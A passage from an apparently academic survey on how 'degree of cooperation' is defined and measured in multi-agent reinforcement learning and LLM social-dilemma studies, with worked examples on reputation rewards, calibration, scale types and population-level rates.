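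This calculation assumes accurate Q-values, but a trained network's Q-values contain errors. It still predicts that agents will mistake defectors for cooperators, which matches the results. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method uses similar differences between Q-values but avoids this problem because it adds up the small differences instead of dividing each one by the value of a whole future of cooperation.

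Detecting who could help whom was easier for agents. When they had to estimate only that, they earned more than mutual defection would have earned them, but much less than when they knew the structure. Both kinds of detection also require every agent to see the full state and everyone's actions.

### Learning the reply

In all these methods, a researcher wrote the rule that turns an estimate of the partner's cooperation into a response. An agent could instead learn this rule, but most attempts keep part of it fixed or avoid the need to estimate cooperation by making it directly visible.

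An early example is *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), in which some agents learn to match how "nice" another agent is. In the game Coins, one version measures niceness by counting recent defections, and another estimates it with a neural network. Both versions earned more in total than selfish agents and led the agent they imitated to cooperate more. The agents learn which actions match a given level of niceness, but the researchers set the goal of matching it.

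Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn to rate each other. In their model, 400 agents on a grid play social dilemmas with their four neighbours. Each agent learns one policy for choosing whether to cooperate and another for rating its neighbours. The ratings combine into a reputation *P* between 0 and 1, although the actions themselves remain all-or-nothing. An agent whose game reward is *r* trains on

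$$r'=\beta r+(1-\beta)\,P\,r$$

where β is the part of the reward that reputation does not affect. By the end of training, cooperators had reputations of about 0.75 and defectors had less than 0.1. Suppose β is 0.5, mutual cooperation pays 1 and exploiting a cooperator pays 1.3. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 then trains on a reward of 0.875, and a defector with a reputation of 0.1 on only 0.715. (The formula also has an odd side effect. When *r* is negative, a good reputation makes the loss larger.)

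Agents that could see reputations but trained on their unmodified rewards cooperated 95% of the time in a mild Prisoner's Dilemma. They never cooperated in a stronger one, where agents trained on the modified reward cooperated 98% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore still design part of the method by hand, but they modify the reward to make defection less rewarding during training instead of instructing agents to punish defectors.

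The method in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to learning the whole reply. In each randomly matched pair, one agent donates any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then sends a public signal from 0 to 1 about the donor. The learner fits a model of how every other agent donates and signals. It then calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its reputation, the donations it later receives and finally its total reward. It adjusts its donations and signals accordingly, without any change to the reward or instruction to reciprocate.

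In the main test, with one conditional cooperator and one constant defector, the learner earned 99% of the reward available from full cooperation. Standard learning methods ended up donating almost nothing to anyone. When each pair met only once, so agents could not repay each other directly, the learner's share of the full-cooperation reward fell to 79%, and it sent the same signal whatever the donor had done.

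This removes the hand-built reply for only one agent. The others follow fixed rules that the researchers wrote, and the learner finds the most profitable response to them, which is not necessarily reciprocal. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against two agents that cooperate according to reputation, the learner also took advantage of partners in good standing. The learner doesn't have to infer cooperation from movements around a map, because every donation is a number between 0 and 1.

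In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), agents learn both a cooperative and a defecting policy without seeing the partner's reward. Each agent predicts how the partner will respond to an action, then uses its own Q-values to estimate the outcome's value from the partner's position. To learn the cooperative policy, it adds this estimate to its own value. With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and equal weight on both players, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate scores cooperation at 3 + 3 and defection at 5 + 0. If it expects defection, the scores are 0 + 5 and 1 + 1, so cooperation scores higher in both cases. Subtracting the estimate instead produces the defecting policy, which tries to harm the partner. The two players must have the same available actions and the same order of payoffs, but the payoffs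 themselves can differ.

Morri and colleagues report that a single agent of this kind can lead ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect. However, the agent still chooses between its two policies with a rule adapted from Lerer and Peysakhovich, switching according to a running total based on the partner's behaviour. The method also covers only two players, partly because directing a punishment at the agent responsible would be harder in larger groups.

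In simple repeated games, agents can learn the reply rule itself. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* studies agents that adjust the two probabilities of a reactive strategy. Populations whose members learned at different speeds reached generous tit-for-tat, which usually rewards cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. These populations recovered from random disturbances in all 500 simulations, while populations whose members all learned at the same speed never recovered.

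The agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) choose among such strategies instead of adjusting one. They moved from constant defection through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat, then cycled between that strategy, unconditional cooperation and the reverse of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to its maximum throughout this cycling. These strategies have only two parameters, the case in which Efferson and colleagues also found lasting cooperation. In both studies, agents respond to moves that are plainly cooperation or defection, so they do not have to estimate a degree of cooperation before learning how to answer it.

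## What a degree of cooperation measures

Researchers use "degree of cooperation" for at least four quantities, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- how often a behaviour occurs, such as the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates;
- the reward weight, or how much another agent's reward counts in training;
- the mixing weight, or how much of a cooperative policy goes into a blend;
- the share of the possible benefit that the partner actually receives.

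Le Gléau and colleagues use a reward weight to train policies, a probability to choose between them, and a normalised difference in value to detect cooperation. They call all three a degree of cooperation, although the three numbers need not be equal.

The share of the possible benefit needs a definition. Fix the environment and the policy of the partner *j*, and let $V_j(\pi)$ be the partner's value when the agent follows policy π. If the agent's choice of policy can give the partner anything from $V_j^{\min}$ to $V_j^{\max}$, the share is

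$$b(\pi)=\frac{V_j(\pi)-V_j^{\min}}{V_j^{\max}-V_j^{\min}}$$

### Four numbers for one agent

Suppose an agent can help its partner by reaching a coin five steps away before the coin disappears, and only one of four moves is right at each step. The agent's cooperative policy, trained with a reward weight of 0.6, always makes the right move. Its defecting policy moves at random. The agent blends the two with a mixing weight of 0.8 on the cooperative policy, so it makes the right move with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.85. It reaches the coin only if it makes five right moves in a row, which happens 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of the time. Depending on the definition, its degree of cooperation is 0.6 (the reward weight), 0.8 (the mixing weight), 0.85 (the probability of a right move at each step) or 0.44 (the probability of reaching the coin).

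In other cases the numbers differ much more. Consider three agents:

- A clumsy altruist cares only about helping and sets out for every one of its partner's coins, but reaches one in five.
- A skilled egoist has excellent aim but lives where apples are so plentiful that firing at a rival would waste its time.
- A willing miner plays Coop Mining, one of the SocialJax games of Guo and colleagues. Gold pays 8 points to each of two to four agents who mine it within three steps of each other. This agent starts on the gold, but no partner ever comes, so the ore reverts to its original state and pays nothing.

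| Agent | Frequency of the behaviour counted | Reward weight | Mixing weight | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy altruist | 1 (sets out for the coin) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Skilled egoist | 1 (does not fire) | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| Willing miner | 0 (gold mined) | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The miner's share is undefined because its partner is absent, so no action can help the partner and the denominator is zero. Counting attempts instead of gold would raise the miner's frequency from 0 to 1.

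An agent that gives a high weight to its partner's reward may still harm that partner. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) points out that an agent has reason to do so whenever its own gain exceeds the partner's weighted loss. With a weight of 0.8, an agent would take 1 point for itself even if its partner lost 1.2, because it counts that loss as only 0.96.

### Ranks and distances

On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts. To say that one value is twice another, we also need a true zero, which length has.

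Wang and colleagues describe their degrees as ordinal. Yet their agent averages its own last degree with its estimate of the partner's, then adds a fixed bonus. Neither operation is meaningful on a purely ordinal scale. Suppose three policies have degrees of 0.1, 0.6 and 1. Squaring these numbers gives 0.01, 0.36 and 1, which preserves the ranking. Now let an agent at the lowest degree move halfway toward a partner at the highest:

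| | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Halfway between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original degrees | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.55, less cooperative than the middle policy |
| Squared degrees | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.505, more cooperative than the middle policy |

The bonus has the same problem. A bonus of 0.05 above full defection on the squared scale is about 0.22 on the original scale, so the agent would give a constant defector more than four times as much.

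The arithmetic makes more sense if we treat the degree strictly as a mixing weight. At 0.6, the agent uses its cooperative policy twice as often as at 0.3. Averaging two mixing weights also gives the same policy as tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two blends. As a measure of the resulting cooperation, however, the degree is still only ordinal. If helping takes one step, the agent helps twice as often at 0.6 as at 0.3. If helping takes five steps and a single step of the defecting policy ruins the attempt, the agent helps 32 times as often.

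Calibrating degrees of cooperation against the partner's payoff would justify adding and averaging them as measures of benefit. A researcher would play each blend against a fixed partner, record the partner's average payoff, and relabel the blends so that equal steps in degree correspond to equal steps in payoff. In the five-step task, mixing weights of 0.76, 0.87 and 0.94 would become degrees of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Wang and colleagues recorded average rewards for many pairs of blends, which is the kind of data this requires, but they calibrated their detector against the mixing weight instead.

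Calibration works only if the partner's payoff rises steadily with the mixing weight. The same labels work for every partner only if the payoff curve also has the same shape whatever the partner does. Verhoeff's payoff formula meets this condition because the partner's payoff is always linear in the agent's degree of cooperation. The Clean Up game does not, because one agent's cleaning may achieve nothing unless two others also clean.

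A researcher also has to choose whether to measure cooperation by its benefit to the recipient or its cost to the cooperator. Both measures give the same degree in the continuous donation game that *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* describes, because a player who cooperates to degree λ incurs a cost of λ*c* and gives the other player a benefit of λ*b*. *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* allows cost and benefit to follow different curves. If benefit grows with the square root of an investment and cost grows in proportion to it, a quarter of the largest investment provides half the largest benefit, so the degree of cooperation is 0.5 by benefit and 0.25 by cost.

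Degrees of cooperation cannot be compared directly between games, even when they are well calibrated. Calibration fixes the meaning of 0 and 1 within a game, but half the possible benefit may be trivial in one game and the difference between eating and starving in another. Raw points are not comparable either, because a designer could multiply every reward by ten without changing which policies are best.

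### The partner and the environment

Leibo and colleagues write their social behaviour metric as α(π), a function of a single policy, but its measured value also depends on the partner and the environment. Suppose a policy fires whenever a rival is in front of the agent. It may fire on 15% of steps if the rival works the same patch of apples, but on only 1% if the rival stays on the far side of the map. With cut-offs of 2% for cooperation and 10% for defection, the same policy would be classified as defecting in the first case and cooperating in the second. Dividing by the time both agents are in play does not correct for the rival's distance.

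The number of wolves per capture depends even more directly on both agents. If one wolf waits beside the prey and its partner never learns to join it, both get the same poor score. A more accurate notation would be $\alpha(\pi_i;\pi_j,E)$, where *E* is the environment. To compare policies, a researcher can hold $\pi_j$ and *E* fixed, or test every policy with the same set of partners.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives a separate behavioural profile for each combination of model, game and opponent. For language models, the environment also includes the wording of the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out a test that presents the same choices as "Cooperate" and "Defect", as cooperating fairly and exploiting, or in terms of risk. The test also varies the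 format of the model's persona and the record of earlier rounds. Researchers rarely vary these details and report them inconsistently.

The partner also determines which differences between strategies are visible. With a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both have a cooperation rate of 1. Several recent studies therefore add measures that depend on the partner's previous moves. *You Only Align Once* (2026) measures how often a team cooperates right after the other team defects. *M3-BENCH* (2026) measures reciprocation as the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates minus the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. The values below follow from these definitions.

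| Measure | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate with a constant cooperator | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation right after the partner defects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation after the partner defects and then cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reciprocation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The names of these measures can mislead. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses "forgiveness" for the measure in the second row, while *M3-BENCH* uses it for the one in the third. Tit-for-tat is therefore completely unforgiving in one study and completely forgiving in the other. These measures also need a partner who defects at least once. Without a defection, the measure in the second row is undefined.

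Other studies supplement the simple rate with further analysis. *SODE* (2026) calculates how often language models cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by round or by episode, and also looks for patterns seen in human cooperation, such as reciprocity.

### What SocialJax counts

Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's total reward does not fully describe its behaviour, so they also count something specific to each SocialJax game.

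| Game | What they count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | coins of an agent's own colour that it collects | how many of the partner's coins it also takes |
| Commons Harvest | apples left on the map | which agent spared them |
| Clean Up | river tiles cleaned | whether enough agents cleaned at the right time |
| Coop Mining | gold mined | attempts that no partner joined |
| Mushrooms | blue mushrooms eaten, which reward everyone except the eater | willingness to eat them when none are available |
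| Gift Refinement | tokens received from others | how many the agent gave |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | cooperative tokens collected | how many defecting tokens the agent also collected |

These are counts, not degrees between 0 and 1, and a higher count does not always mean a better result for the group. In the open version of Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues compared agents trained on their own rewards, agents trained on the group's reward, and agents with a social value orientation of 90°:

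| Training | Apples left | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.9 | 67 |
| Group's reward | 23.7 | 420 |
| Orientation of 90° | 37.7 | 255 |

The 90° agents left the most apples but earned much less than agents trained on the group's reward. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others to pick, and in extreme cases pick none. Under this measure, wasted apples then count as evidence of cooperation.

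In Clean Up, similar amounts of cleaning led to very different rewards. Agents trained on the group's reward cleaned about 110 tiles and earned a reward of 970. With the best level of reward exchange, agents cleaned about 107 tiles and earned 1,780.

In Coins, the count of own coins taken rises from 101 for selfish agents to 164 for agents trained on the group's reward, while total reward rises from 39 to 164. Each coin that an agent takes from its partner lowers the total by 1, so the selfish pair's total implies that they took about 60 of each other's coins. A single agent's count may not show whether it also takes its partner's coins, since an agent that takes 80 of its own coins and 80 of its partner's has the same count as one that takes only 80 of its own.

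In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect cooperative and defecting tokens, and when two agents meet, their payoffs depend on the share of each type that they hold. The payoff rule is Verhoeff's formula with R = 3, P = 1, S = −1 and T = 5, so an agent's share of cooperative tokens is exactly its degree of cooperation in that encounter. Guo and colleagues instead report the number of cooperative tokens, which is a much worse measure of degree. An agent with eight tokens of each type scores higher than one with four cooperative tokens and no defecting ones, even though their degrees are 0.5 and 1.

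### One agent or a whole population

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) measures the share of 900 agents that cooperate at each step, averaged over 5,000 steps. Weng and Lee chose this measure partly to avoid classifying agents that sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect. It describes the population well but doesn't show how individual agents behave. A rate of one half could mean that 450 agents always cooperate and 450 never do, or that all 900 cooperate half the time. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to record a rate for each agent and report how much the rates vary.

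A game's payoffs may not determine how strategies are distributed across a population. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* analyses Hawk-Dove, which has the same structure as Chicken. Without mutation, the game's equilibrium fixes only the population's average behaviour, so any distribution of strategies with that average is an equilibrium.

Populations with the same average can still affect other players differently. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, simulated 100,000 players on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight neighbours. Some were bots that never changed their strategy, while the others tended to imitate neighbours with higher payoffs. The bots' average level of cooperation was always 0.9, but it took three forms:

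| The bots | Effect on ordinary players' cooperation |
|---|---|
| 90% always cooperate and 10% always defect | lower when the dilemma is mild |
| All cooperate to degree 0.9 | lower when the dilemma is mild |
| All cooperate with probability 0.9 | higher |

These results are for players who imitate success closely. Si and colleagues attribute the difference to the bots' occasional defections. A bot that cooperates with probability 0.9 sometimes defects and earns more than a neighbour who always defects. Ordinary players may then copy the bot's mostly cooperative strategy. A bot that always cooperates to degree 0.9 rarely earns enough for anyone to copy it. The three versions differed in the ordinary players' options as well as in the bots.

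The same problem appears with only two agents. Wei and colleagues trained pairs in a difficult version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean fail. They compared agents trained on the pair's average reward with agents that also preferred fairness. Evenness is 1 when both agents clean equally often and 0 when one does all the cleaning.

| Training | Cleaning actions per step, both agents together | Evenness of cleaning | Total reward per step |
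|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Concern for the other agent and for fairness | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

The pairs cleaned almost equally often, but one pair's reward was about 40% lower. In all ten runs with the average reward, one agent cleaned and the other collected apples. The average gave the partner's reward the same weight as the collector's own, but the collector never cleaned.

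A group's share of its possible reward also doesn't show how evenly the reward is divided. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) divides two players' joint reward by its maximum, 140. A total of 70 scores 0.5 whether each player earns 35 or one earns everything, so the study also reports a measure of inequality. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) addresses this by using the worst-off agent's reward as a second objective.

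The choices available can also change a population's cooperation rate. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, let some people choose between cooperating and defecting, and let others choose a probability of cooperating. They expected more cooperation from the second group but found less, even after accounting for what people believed others would do. A rate measured with two options is therefore not just a rounded version of the rate people would produce if they could choose a probability.

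### When two labels are enough

Labelling policies as cooperative or defecting loses little information when their behaviour is close to either extreme. For example, *CoopEval* (2026) found that, without a mechanism to support cooperation, modern language models consistently defected in all four of its social dilemmas, most often 100% of the time. Two labels are also enough to test whether a game contains a social dilemma, and they require far fewer simulations than a finer scale.

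Labeling policies only as cooperating or defecting can mislead when intermediate levels affect the outcome. In one of Sasaki and Okada's snowdrift games, the population converges until every player invests half the maximum. If players could invest only everything or nothing, their formulas predict that half the players would invest. The two-choice model therefore gives the correct average level of cooperation but underestimates the average payoff.

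The cut-off can also depend on what a researcher is comparing. Weng and Lee say that cooperation has collapsed when the rate falls below 0.55 in populations that share one neural network, but below 0.15 in populations divided into ten groups with separate networks. They chose different values because the grouped populations cooperated much less to begin with. A rate of 0.3 counts as collapse in a population that shares one network but not in a grouped one. The labels are therefore not directly comparable between the two kinds of population, though this does not undermine the comparison of trends.

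Moving the cut-off shows whether the labels depend on it. Wei and colleagues call an agent a cleaner if it cleans at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. When they trained agents on the average reward, one agent in each pair cleaned about 280 times and the other never did, so almost any cut-off would give the same labels. With the preference for fairness, the two agents averaged about 190 and 110 cleaning actions. Raising the cut-off to 150 would change the second agent's label from cleaner to free rider, although its behaviour would be the same.
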